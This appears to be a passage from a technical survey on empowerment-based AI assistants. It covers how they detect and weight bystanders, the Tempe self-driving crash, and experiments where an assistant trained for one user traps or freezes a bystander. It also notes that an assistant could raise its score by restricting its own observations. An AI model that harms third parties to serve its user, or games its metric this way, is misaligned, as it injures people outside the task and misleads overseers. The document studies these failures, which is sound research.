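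The results in larger environments are good. In a game where two agents must stand on either side of an apple to collect it, a helper trained on immediate choice served the leader about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In another test, an agent handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the agent gave out resources at random, 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice, and 8% of the time when it was trained on their real rewards. But in the apple game the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so that estimation errors would not affect the comparison. They therefore tested the measure with a perfect model.

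Myers and colleagues learn the mutual information itself. They train one neural network to score how well a later state fits the current state and both agents' actions, and another to do the same without the person's action. The difference between the scores estimates

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

and the average of this quantity is the mutual information. On a wet floor, the person's action doesn't help to predict the later state, so the estimate goes to 0 as it should. The price is that the assistant has to see every action the person takes, and has to learn by trial and error in the person's company.

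With two blocks on Du and colleagues' grid, this method and AvE ended up about equally good. With five, seven or ten blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In three kitchens of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the new method scored 72, 8.4 and 91. A random assistant scored 59, 6.0 and 69, and AvE 37, 5.7 and 5.1. The partners in these tests were simulated, including one that imitated a human's way of playing, and Myers and colleagues say that real people may behave differently. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score that way. (A further problem, harm to third parties, is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.)

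### How far ahead to look

The choice of horizon can make a helper obstruct the agent it is meant to help. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helper in two small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end hallway and the helper only had to stay out of the way. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper did both. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it blocked the entrance to the hallway, because the leader has few options inside a dead end.

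Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE on the same grids with horizons from 1 to 12. It opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and left the hallway free only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both. They suspect that the proxy partly measures the helper's own options.

A mail room with one door is also a dead end. At a horizon of one step, a person inside can step out or stay, which is 1 bit of choice. A person at a junction outside can go four ways or stay, which is 2.3 bits. A robot that maximises E's choice one step ahead would therefore prefer to keep E out. A penalty that counts only losses doesn't reward the robot for this, but it also doesn't stop the robot from blocking the doorway when its own task takes it there. E then has four options left at the junction, or 2 bits, which still counts as more choice than the 1 bit E would have inside.

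Looking further ahead fixes this, but it needs a more accurate model. A model that predicts each of E's steps with 95% accuracy gets twelve steps in a row right only 54% of the time. Salge and Polani also note that short horizons can miss how some restrictions on what people can do now, such as environmental laws, protect what they can do later.

### Language-model agents

A coding assistant faces far too many states for any of these calculations. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use predictability as a stand-in. The state is the text of the program, and the person's action is the next piece of text, $\ell$. If $\ell^+$ is the later text,

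$$I(\ell;\ell^+)=H(\ell)-H(\ell\mid\ell^+)\le H(\ell)$$

Predictable text carries little information, so the person gains little by writing it. The Empower method trains the assistant to write the longest continuation to which a pretrained language model assigns a probability above $2^{-\eta}$, then stop and let the person decide. The designer chooses the threshold $\eta$.

In simulations where a language model played the programmer, training with Empower more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative for one of the assistant models. The same language model had written the training programs, so the assistant had been trained on its partner's style, but Empower also did better than the alternatives with a different simulated programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. The Empower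 assistant made fewer suggestions per person (208, compared with 333), and participants accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%).

The simulations used $\eta=0.32$, so the assistant wrote only text with a probability of at least 80%. People in a pilot study preferred $\eta=4$, which lowers that threshold to 6%. The theory does not predict either value.

Empower uses a language model to predict what a programmer would write next, but the model isn't given the problem the programmer is solving. Its errors harm people with unusual plans. If the model assigns 90% probability to the common way of sorting a list and the programmer needs the uncommon one, the assistant fills in the common one where the programmer had a decision to make. The measure also treats all unpredictable text alike, so four equally likely variable names count for 2 bits, the same as four equally likely algorithms.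 Ellis and colleagues tested Empower only on competitive programming problems and expect that ordinary code may need a better predictor.

Here is what each method has to assume or learn about the other person:

| Method | What their actions do | How they choose actions | How far ahead | What counts as a different outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salge and Polani | Supplied model of movement and senses | Whatever carries most information | A few steps, set by the designer | The person's position |
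| Du and colleagues | Supplied simulator and list of moves | At random | Set by the designer | Positions of person and blocks, or of the spacecraft |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Frequencies of observed moves | As observed | 1, 3 or 12 steps on the grids | Any difference in the state, given the helper's own actions |
| Myers and colleagues | Learned, from visible actions | As observed | Random, nearer times more likely | Any difference the networks learn to notice |
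| Ellis and colleagues | Each piece of text extends the program | As a language model predicts | The next piece of text | Any difference in the text |

### Control over things nobody cares about

The main objection to empowerment is that it counts every distinguishable outcome equally. Suppose E can bring about 16 different outcomes within the horizon, one of which is fetching a package, so E has 4 bits. If the robot takes away the package, E is left with 3.91 bits. If the robot also unlocks a storeroom with two empty shelves that E can walk up to, E has 17 outcomes and 4.09 bits. By this measure E is better off than before, even though E can no longer fetch the package.

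Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, turn the objection into a theorem. They construct environments in which an assistant that maximises empowerment chooses an interface with unlimited control over things that matter to none of the person's possible goals, and rejects one through which the person could attain every goal. They also prove a chain of inequalities:

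$$B(s)\;\le\;I(G;\xi)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathrm{Emp}(s)$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, $\xi$ is the path of states that follows, and $B(s)$ is a number that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. The two middle terms are how much an observer could learn about the goal from the path, and how much information the person's real actions put into the path. Empowerment is therefore an upper bound on $B(s)$. When it falls close to zero, the person can't reliably attain many different goals, so a penalty on lost empowerment detects a total loss of control, but it can't detect a loss when new, useless options keep empowerment from falling.

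These failures are extreme cases, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations in random one-step environments that excluded them. The measures were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

In another of their examples, a cabinet has five labelled drawers, each holding a different key, and a robot moves every label along by one. E's empowerment is still $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, because each drawer gives a different key. But E, who trusts the labels, gets the wrong key every time. Channel capacity is calculated as if the person knew what each action does, which means assuming they know the building as perfectly as the optimal planner does.

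Defenders of empowerment have several replies. Franzmeyer and colleagues appeal to a result by Turner and colleagues, who showed that under certain symmetries most reward functions favour actions that keep more states within reach. That supports empowerment for an average over many possible goals, and Franzmeyer and colleagues say that it guarantees nothing for any one agent. Myers and colleagues prove something similar for effective empowerment. For a long enough horizon, and for a Boltzmann-rational person with parameter $\beta$,

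$$\sqrt{\text{effective empowerment}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\times\text{average reward}$$

so a person with high effective empowerment must also be getting a reasonable reward. The theorem assumes that the person is as likely to want any state as any other, and the objection is precisely that people aren't. It also assumes that every state is reachable, and uses this to conclude that the starting point stops mattering in the long run. Where a robot can lose the only key for good, the starting point matters a great deal.

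A more practical reply is to measure only the abilities worth preserving, which Salge and Polani suggest doing through the choice of sensors. For E, that would mean counting whether E has a package and ignoring the storeroom shelves. Effective empowerment does some of this automatically, since outcomes that nobody pursues add nothing to it. Both remedies bring back assumptions about what people want, through the designer's choice of sensors or through the person's habits. Myers and colleagues concede that even then empowerment can conflict with someone's goal. Having a child reduces the number of places a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason.

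Heitzig and Potham criticize empowerment for ignoring both people's goals and their limited rationality. Du and colleagues suggest using goal inference when the goals are few and known, and empowerment otherwise. In their failed runs, switching to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal, because the person was standing right next to it. This combination seems the most promising way to handle me-too errors in goal lists, but the robot would still have to detect that its list was wrong.

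Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove their results for the person in the robot's model, and the results apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. They also offer a check based on records of what happened, which compares how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often they would attain it by chance. A designer can estimate both rates from logs. In the mail room, the swapped labels would show up quickly because people would keep leaving without their packages. But if E gives up after a few failures and stops coming, the logs will soon contain nothing new about E.

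## Missing, inventing and miscounting bystanders

The robot can take E's goals, abilities and habits into account only if E is on its list of bystanders. It also has to keep the coat stand off the list, so it needs a rule for telling agents from other things.

### Telling agents from objects

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that uses only behaviour. An observer compares two explanations of the path that something takes. A device reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it, while an agent chooses moves that bring it closer to a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

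$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of the path over all the agents the observer considers, and $M_d$ is the same average over all the devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their agents each wanted one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the next cell. A triangle running in circles came out as a device, and one heading straight for a balloon came out as an agent. So did one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

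The test can mistake people who change their minds for devices. One triangle set off towards a balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer assumed that agents keep the same goal, the device explanation was about $10^{12}$ times as probable as the agent explanation. When the observer allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation was more than $10^{14}$ times as probable as the device explanation.

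The method also has trouble with goals that aren't on its list. Suppose something moves ten steps straight down an empty corridor. If one of the four listed goals is ahead of it and the other three are behind, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give an 87% chance that it is an agent. If all four are behind it, the chance is 0.04%. So if E walks away from all four towards a mail room that isn't on the list, the robot will conclude that E is a device and has no options to protect. The robot would also assign an 87% chance of being an agent to a trolley with a loose brake that rolled ten steps towards one listed goal and away from the other three.

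Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test of this kind depends only on what a thing actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to block anything. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In their example of an agent, a mouse stands between two squares and goes right, where the cheese is 90% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse goes left once it learns of the change.

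To test E, the robot would move the packages to another room, tell E, and see whether E goes there instead. Telling people about a change is easy, and Kenton and colleagues expect their method to classify humans reliably. But the test has to include a change that the person knows and cares about. Someone who collects the mail at noon out of habit, and still walks to the old room the next day, would look like a non-agent, like a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

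Kenton and colleagues also give two cases in which their own method goes wrong:

- If two agents share a goal, the method merges them into one. Two colleagues who fetch mail for the same department would count as a single bystander.
- If an agent benefits only through someone else's response to its policy, the method treats its choices as chance. Suppose A tidies the mail room every week because a colleague who likes it tidy carries A's parcels upstairs. The colleague responds to the habit and not to any particular week, so A's tidying would look like part of the weather.

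The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the model omits a decision, the method labels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision instead. A robot that records when the mail-room door opens, but not who opens it, would find that the door opens at different times when the packages move, and would conclude that the door is the agent.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. Whether something is an agent depends on four choices by the observer: where to draw its boundary, which causal variables to use, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have that as its goal. Whether a stick and the person holding it count as one system may depend on what the person is doing. The argument is philosophical,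 and the paper leaves a formal proof to future work.

In Abel and colleagues' account, whether something counts as an agent depends on the four choices, so any misclassification comes from those choices. A loose standard for goals would put the coffee machine on the robot's list of bystanders. A strict standard for adaptation would remove the person who always comes at noon. If the designer draws the boundary around a department, five people become one bystander. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for making these choices are defensible. When a penalty is meant to protect people, the designer can avoid much of this problem by asking the narrower question of whether something is a person, rather than whether it is an agent. This would include someone asleep at a desk, who fails most tests of behaviour but still has options to lose.

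### The Tempe crash

A self-driving car also has to decide which objects around it are people. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, includes a timeline of how the software classified her.

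| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
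| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected her in time and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as if she had just appeared. It predicted an object's path from the object's typical goal, such as following the traffic in its lane, but assigned no goal to unknown objects. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, because its designers had not provided for jaywalkers. If the software had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her speed and direction, even without a goal.

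When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for a hazard that didn't exist. The delay reduced the harm from invented hazards but increased the harm from real ones that the car detected late. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had poorly managed the software's known limits. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

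The crash happened more than eight years ago, with software still in development, so it is weak evidence about the cars on the road now. But it shows that detecting a bystander isn't enough, because a robot can detect a person for several seconds without classifying them as a person.

### Whom detectors miss

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images taken by vehicle cameras. On average, the detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps by sex (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points) were small, but at night the detectors missed women significantly more often than men. The researchers labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so the missed children were not hidden behind parked cars.

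*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that artificially darkening photographs lowered a detector's performance for every skin tone. When the researchers used the same number of images for each tone, the detector still found a larger share of the people with lighter skin, although its confidence in the people it found did not differ significantly between tones.

These tests probably overstate how often a moving car would miss someone altogether, because they use single images, and a car that misses a child in one image may find the child in the next. Newer methods also include a second look. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that adds hypothetical objects to the scene, checks which of them would change the car's plan, and uses the results to decide where to look more closely. It found 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that a quick first pass had missed. In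 images where the car needed to brake, the first pass found the relevant object 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the second look raised this to between 92% and 97%.

The mail room robot could use the same trick. If its list has only A, B, C and D, it plans to leave the key in Room 2. Adding another hypothetical user like C doesn't change that plan, but adding one who can enter only the Common Area does, so the robot should check whether such a person exists before leaving the key.

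These driving systems try to avoid hitting people, not to preserve their options, so the results are evidence only about detection. Detection is also harder in one respect for an option-preservation penalty, because a car needs to find the people near its path, but E may be on another floor or on holiday when the robot puts down the key. A better camera won't help, so the robot would have to infer that E exists from something like a name on a parcel. A software agent might use the list of accounts with access to a folder, but some of those accounts may belong to automated services, and several people may share one login.

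### Counting in the mail room

The effect of a wrong list depends on how the objective weights the people on it. The original considerate objective divides a caring coefficient of 25 among all the possible users, so each user counts for less as the list grows. The version with a separate coefficient for each person can give everyone a fixed weight of 5. The two versions give the same scores when the list is right.

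The table compares them when the list is wrong. Each cell gives the modelled scores for Room 1, Room 2 and the Common Area, in that order, followed by the robot's choice.

| Robot's list | 25 shared among everyone | 5 for each person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to E | 10, 19, 21: Common Area | 10, 19, 21: Common Area |
| E missing | 12.5, 24, 21: Room 2 | 10, 19, 16: Room 2 |
| Three false agents who can enter only Room 1 | 15.6, 11.5, 11.6: Room 1 | 25, 19, 21: Room 1 |
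| Four false agents who can enter everywhere | 16.7, 21.2, 21: Room 2 | 30, 39, 41: Common Area |
| Four false agents who can enter nowhere | 5.6, 10.1, 9.9: Room 2 | 10, 19, 21: Common Area |

Leaving E out sends the key to Room 2 in both versions, however large the weight.

The three false agents in Room 1 might be robot vacuum cleaners that never leave it. They move purposefully towards their charging docks, so Orseau and colleagues' test could easily classify them as agents. If the robot also thinks they may want packages, it leaves the key in Room 1, where A, B and E can't reach it. The true score then falls from 21 to 10, compared with 19 when the robot misses E, so inventing bystanders can do more harm than missing one. When the weight is shared, two vacuum cleaners are enough to change where the robot leaves the key.

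When the weight is shared, false agents who can enter everywhere reduce E's share, even though any place suits them. Extra errands on a list of goals have the same effect. With nine people on the list, E's share is 2.8 steps, too little to justify the 3 extra steps to the Common Area. Four mannequins that can't enter any room would reduce it just as much. Real people also reduce E's share, so E would lose the key if four more colleagues with full access joined the office.

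A fixed weight for each person prevents this, because a false agent then affects the choice only if the places differ for that agent. The drawback is that the total weight on other people grows with their number. In a building with 200 users like E, the robot would take up to 1,000 extra steps so that all of them could get the key, even if 190 of them were dormant accounts, whereas with a shared weight it would never take more than 25.

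With a fixed weight, the robot can treat doubt about whether E exists like doubt about whether E wants a package. If it is 70% sure that E exists, it still walks to the Common Area. But if its detector reports only people it is at least 80% sure of, the detector omits E and the key goes to Room 2. Under worst-case rules, a single agent that doesn't exist can decide the outcome.

### Adding up power across people

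Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power $I_h$ of each person $h$ into an aggregate:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the formula favours the weakest. Someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, and someone with 10 bits adds almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. For example, adding an all-powerful person should leave $P$ unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise it.

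Suppose that $\xi=1$ and three people have 3 bits each. The sum is 3/8, so $P=1.415$. If one of them loses a bit, the sum rises to 4/8 and $P$ falls to 1, so the loss costs 0.415. Now suppose that the robot's list also includes a false agent with 0 bits. The sum goes from 1.375 to 1.5, and the same loss costs only 0.126. In general, when someone loses one bit, $P$ falls by

$$\log_2\!\left(1+(2^{\xi}-1)\frac{w}{S}\right)$$

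where $w$ is that person's term in the sum and $S$ is the whole sum. The cost of a loss therefore depends on the person's share of the sum, and a powerless false agent takes up most of it.

| On the robot's list | Cost of one real person's lost bit, $\xi=1$ | Cost, $\xi=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people with 3 bits | 0.415 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus a false agent with 10 bits | 0.414 | 1.000 |
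| The same, plus a false agent with 3 bits | 0.322 | 0.807 |
| The same, plus a false agent with 0 bits | 0.126 | 0.063 |

Raising $\xi$ is meant to protect the weakest people more. It does so when the list of bystanders is correct, but it halves the real people's protection when the list includes a powerless false agent.

The objects a robot is most likely to mistake for people, such as mannequins and posters, can't do anything. A mannequin in a glass case looks to the robot like a trapped person with no options. If the robot believes that opening the case would give the mannequin 1 bit, it would gain by opening it even if that took 1 bit from each of the three real people. The sum would fall from 1.375 to 1.25, and $P$ would rise by 0.14.

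Missing a powerless person is the worst omission. Suppose A, B, C and D have 3 bits each, E has 1 bit, and $\xi=1$. Losing a bit should lower $P$ by 0.585 if the bit is E's and by 0.170 if it is A's. A robot that has left E off its list calculates no loss from taking E's last bit. It also calculates a loss of 0.322 from taking a bit from A, nearly twice the correct amount, because A's share of the sum has doubled. If it has to choose between taking a bit from A and taking one from E, it will always take E's. The children whom detectors miss probably also have fewer options than adults, in which case detection errors fall on the people this formula is meant to favour.

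Heitzig and Potham prove that other people's gains can't always make up for one person's loss. If several people have 1 bit each, taking the last bit from one of them can't be offset by any increase for up to $2^{\xi}-1$ of the others. With $\xi=1$, that means one other person. But if the robot invents two more people with 1 bit each, raising both to slightly more than 2 bits offsets the real person's loss, even though no real person has gained anything.

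A designer could instead penalise each person's lost bits separately and add up the penalties. A mannequin whose power doesn't change would then have no effect on anyone else's protection. But the penalty for a lost bit would be the same whether the person had ten bits or one, so the formula would no longer favour the weakest. These figures suggest that the question of who counts as human matters even in an office with three people and a mannequin, although Heitzig and Potham expect it to arise in very large settings.

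### The garden and the fence

Counting someone several times has the same effect as giving them several times the weight. An experiment by Alamdari and colleagues shows how too much weight on one agent can harm another. Three agents want to get from the same starting point to the same exit, and each loses 1 point per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. Agent 1, the acting agent, gives a weight of 1 each to its own reward and agent 3's, and the researchers vary the weight it gives to agent 2's.

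| Weight on agent 2 | What agent 1 does | Effect on agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Walks through the garden | None |
| 1 | Walks around it | None |
| 10 | Builds a fence, at a cost of 50 points | Has to take the longer path |

Agent 1 knows about the garden in every row, so in the first row it gives a known bystander no weight. In the last row, the fence also keeps other agents out. Suppose agent 3 would otherwise cross the garden, and the longer path takes 4 more steps (an illustrative figure). The fence then causes a loss of 54 points, 4 of them agent 3's, and saves agent 2 from losing 20, so agent 1 builds it when the weight on agent 2 is above 2.7.

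A counting error can have the same result. With a weight of 1 for each person, if agent 1 mistakes agent 2 for three people who each lose 20 points, the fence appears to save 60 points and take away 54. Agent 1 builds it, and agent 3 has to walk around a garden whose owner would have lost only 20 points. If agent 1 instead leaves agent 3 off its list, it sees no reason to build the fence, because it can walk around the garden. Agent 3 then keeps the short path and tramples the garden.

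The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but the weight at which agent 1 builds the fence depends on the researchers' figures of 20 and 50. Alamdari and colleagues note that agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. If agent 2's loss were recorded as 60 instead of 20, agent 1 would build the fence at a weight of 1, even with everyone counted correctly.

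## Leaving a known bystander out of the objective

A robot can see E every day, predict E's path down the corridor, and still give no weight to whether E gets any mail. Such a robot treats E as a moving obstacle. This can be worse for E than not being detected, because the robot can gain by getting E out of the way, whereas a robot that hasn't noticed E harms E only by accident.

Suppose the robot carries parcels for A, and E uses the same corridor. On half of the trips they meet and the robot waits 4 steps, so E costs it 2 steps per trip on average. For 1 extra step per trip, the robot can shut a door that keeps E out of the corridor and away from the key. (These step counts are illustrative.)

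| How the robot treats E | Steps saved by shutting the door | Cost of shutting it | Weight on E's lost access | Total | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't detect E | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Leaves it open |
| Moving obstacle | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Shuts it |
| Bystander with a weight of 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 | Leaves it open |

Better sensors move the robot from the first row to the second, where E loses the mail. Reaching the third row requires a change to the objective.

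A robot has to predict what everyone else will do to work out what A can do, so treating other people as background isn't always a mistake. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that the others might have, but they also give each of those people a term of their own in the total. The penalty doesn't protect E's options when E appears only in the prediction of A's chances.

### Other people as noise

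Some formulas for empowerment, the measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next, count other people as interference. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise on that signal. When an agent controls a single quantity, their formula reduces to

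$$\text{empowerment}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N+I}\right)$$

where $S$ is the strength of the agent's own effect, $N$ is the noise in its sensor and $I$ is the effect of the others. With $S=4$, $N=1$ and $I=3$, the agent has 0.5 bits. If the others stopped moving, it would have 1.16 bits. An assistant that maximises A's empowerment by this formula therefore gains from making E do less.

Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips, each controlled by its own agent. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent swung upright, stayed there and held the weaker one back through the tendon. When the agents had similar strength, both could stand upright together.

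They also simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader, measured as control over its own heading. The leader's empowerment rose, but the other 99 lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction, while the leader moved against them. The objective did not count this loss. Each agent also used a very simple model of the others, choosing its action as if they would all do nothing.

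### Measuring what the bystander loses

An assistant in a family home may have one person to care for and several others around. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, point out that earlier work on empowerment assumed one assistant and one person, although caregivers and relatives often share the space. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a longer paper from the same group, defines the resulting harm as bystander disempowerment, the drop in the bystander's empowerment relative to a reference assistant:

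$$D_B=\mathcal{E}_B(\text{reference})-\mathcal{E}_B(\text{assistant})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_B$ is the bystander's average empowerment when the named assistant is present. The reference can be an assistant that does nothing or one that acts at random. If the bystander has 1.2 bits with the reference and 0.9 with the trained assistant, $D_B$ is 0.3 bits.

The paper also gives a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. In some situations, the action that is best for the user costs the bystander something. Let $\eta$ be the share of the time that the assistant spends in such situations, $\delta_B$ the least that the bystander loses there, and $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ the most that the bystander can gain on average from everything the assistant does elsewhere. The bystander ends up worse off whenever

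$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the assistant spends 30% of its time on such trade-offs and the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits in each, for an average loss of at least 0.15 bits. If the assistant's other actions gain the bystander at most 0.1 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.05 bits overall. If they could gain the bystander 0.2 bits, the condition doesn't determine whether the bystander loses overall.

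The condition doesn't depend on anyone's goals, so it can hold even when the user and the bystander want different, compatible things. It is enough that the assistant is often in situations where helping one of them reduces the other's options.

### Disempower-Grid

The researchers tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid environments with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward by reaching their own goal, and neither's reward depends on the other's. Both follow fixed policies, while the assistant, which sees both of them, learns by trial and error.

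An earlier version of the paper includes four hand-built layouts, one for each level of the assistant's ability. In each, the user started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to increase the user's options. It harmed the bystander in a different way each time.

| What the assistant can do | How the bystander lost options |
| --- | --- |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | It pushed a box into the mouth of a hallway with the bystander inside, and never pulled it back |
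| Only push the boxes next to it | It did similar damage but had no way to undo it |
| Move any box from a distance | It blocked the bystander with boxes, without being near either person |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the push-and-pull layout, the harm was unnecessary, because the assistant could have helped the user equally by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It had learned nothing about how much the hallway mattered to the bystander, because only the user's options affected its reward. Removing its ability to pull made it less useful to the user but left the bystander's loss about the same, so weakening an assistant is a poor substitute for including the bystander in its objective.

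The main experiment tests two objectives and the four levels of ability on 400 random layouts of a 5×5 grid. One assistant maximises the user's empowerment. The other maximises the user's chance of reaching their goal, which the researchers call goal inference. Bystander disempowerment occurred in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the objective and ability. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander, with 27% under empowerment and 96% under goal inference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who cite the result, give a range of 27% to 56% for assistants that maximise empowerment.

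The researchers hypothesize that the empowerment calculation models the bystander as moving at random, which gives the assistant less reason to freeze them. Stopping someone who isn't heading anywhere does little for the user. A real bystander may be walking towards the narrow passage that the user needs, and an assistant rewarded for the user's arrival can learn that freezing this person gets the user there sooner. If the hypothesis is right, a worse model of the bystander protected them, as in the mail room, where the robot that couldn't see E left the door open.

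This is only a hypothesis, and the hand-built layout with freezing is some evidence against a strong version of it. The assistant there learned to freeze the bystander from the user's empowerment alone, and freezing went together with higher empowerment for the user. In Shah and colleagues' formula, random movement near the user is noise, so a random mover can also be worth stopping. The two objectives also differ in that the goal-inference assistant is given the user's goal rather than inferring it (Appendix B of the longer paper). The 96% is therefore the rate for an assistant that knows exactly what its user wants. A real assistant would sometimes guess the goal wrongly, and its rate could be higher or lower. To test the hypothesis directly, one could keep the goal-reaching objective and replace the bystander with a random mover.

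The percentages depend heavily on how the layouts were made. The program that generates the layouts puts the user in a cell with few free neighbours and places boxes around that cell. It keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path and discards any layout in which the bystander couldn't reach their goal. So every layout starts with a trapped user who has a lot to gain and a free bystander who has a lot to lose. The researchers acknowledge that disempowerment doesn't occur in every arrangement and needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The percentages are good evidence that the assistant's objective and abilities matter, but they don't show how often disempowerment would happen in a house. They also don't show how much each bystander lost.

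### The bystander model inside the measurement

To find out whether the bystander lost anything, the researchers need their own model of the bystander. Their program tries each of the bystander's possible first actions many times. After that, everyone moves at random, and the program records where the bystander is after three steps in total. The bystander's empowerment is the information that the first action gives about that final position.

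Treating every step after the first as random makes people look much less capable than they are. Someone in a large open space who can step in four directions or stay put can deliberately reach any of 25 cells in three steps, which is 4.64 bits. The measure gives them 0.71 bits because it assumes they choose the first step and take the other two at random.

The short horizon misses some losses completely. If the assistant blocks a hallway four cells ahead of the bystander, the bystander's possible positions after three steps are the same as before, so the measured loss is zero until they walk closer. Few things are that far away on a 5×5 grid, but most things in an office are.

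A measure that counts only the positions a bystander can reach misses other losses. In some of the experiments, people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. A box on top of the key blocks one cell and also prevents the bystander from getting any reward, but the measure includes at most the loss of the cell.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant moves at random during those three steps, even after training. So an assistant gets no credit for always lifting the box as soon as the bystander approaches, and one that always shuts the door as the bystander reaches it gets no blame until the door is shut.

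The random reference assistant may matter most when freezing is possible, because it sometimes freezes people too. If it picks the freeze action one time in ten and each freeze lasts four steps, the bystander spends about 34% of the time frozen, with no empowerment.

| Assistant | Bystander's empowerment in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 0.71 |
| Acts at random, freezes one time in ten | 0.47 |
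| Never freezes, but blocks a way out worth 0.15 | 0.56 |

The last assistant leaves the bystander 0.15 bits worse off than the assistant that does nothing, but 0.09 bits better off than the random one, so the layout counts as harmless when the random assistant is the baseline. The freezing rate and the value of the exit are illustrative. This choice of baseline could explain part of the fall to 27%. It can't explain the 96%, because a goal-reaching assistant that did worse than one that freezes at random must have harmed the bystander a good deal.

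### Counting both people

The obvious repair is to put the bystander in the objective. Work on robots in crowds had already moved that way. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an agent which maximises its own empowerment will try to push others away, and instead rewards the robot for the empowerment of the people it moves among. In joint empowerment, the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment:

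$$\mathcal{E}_U(s)+\mathcal{E}_B(s)$$

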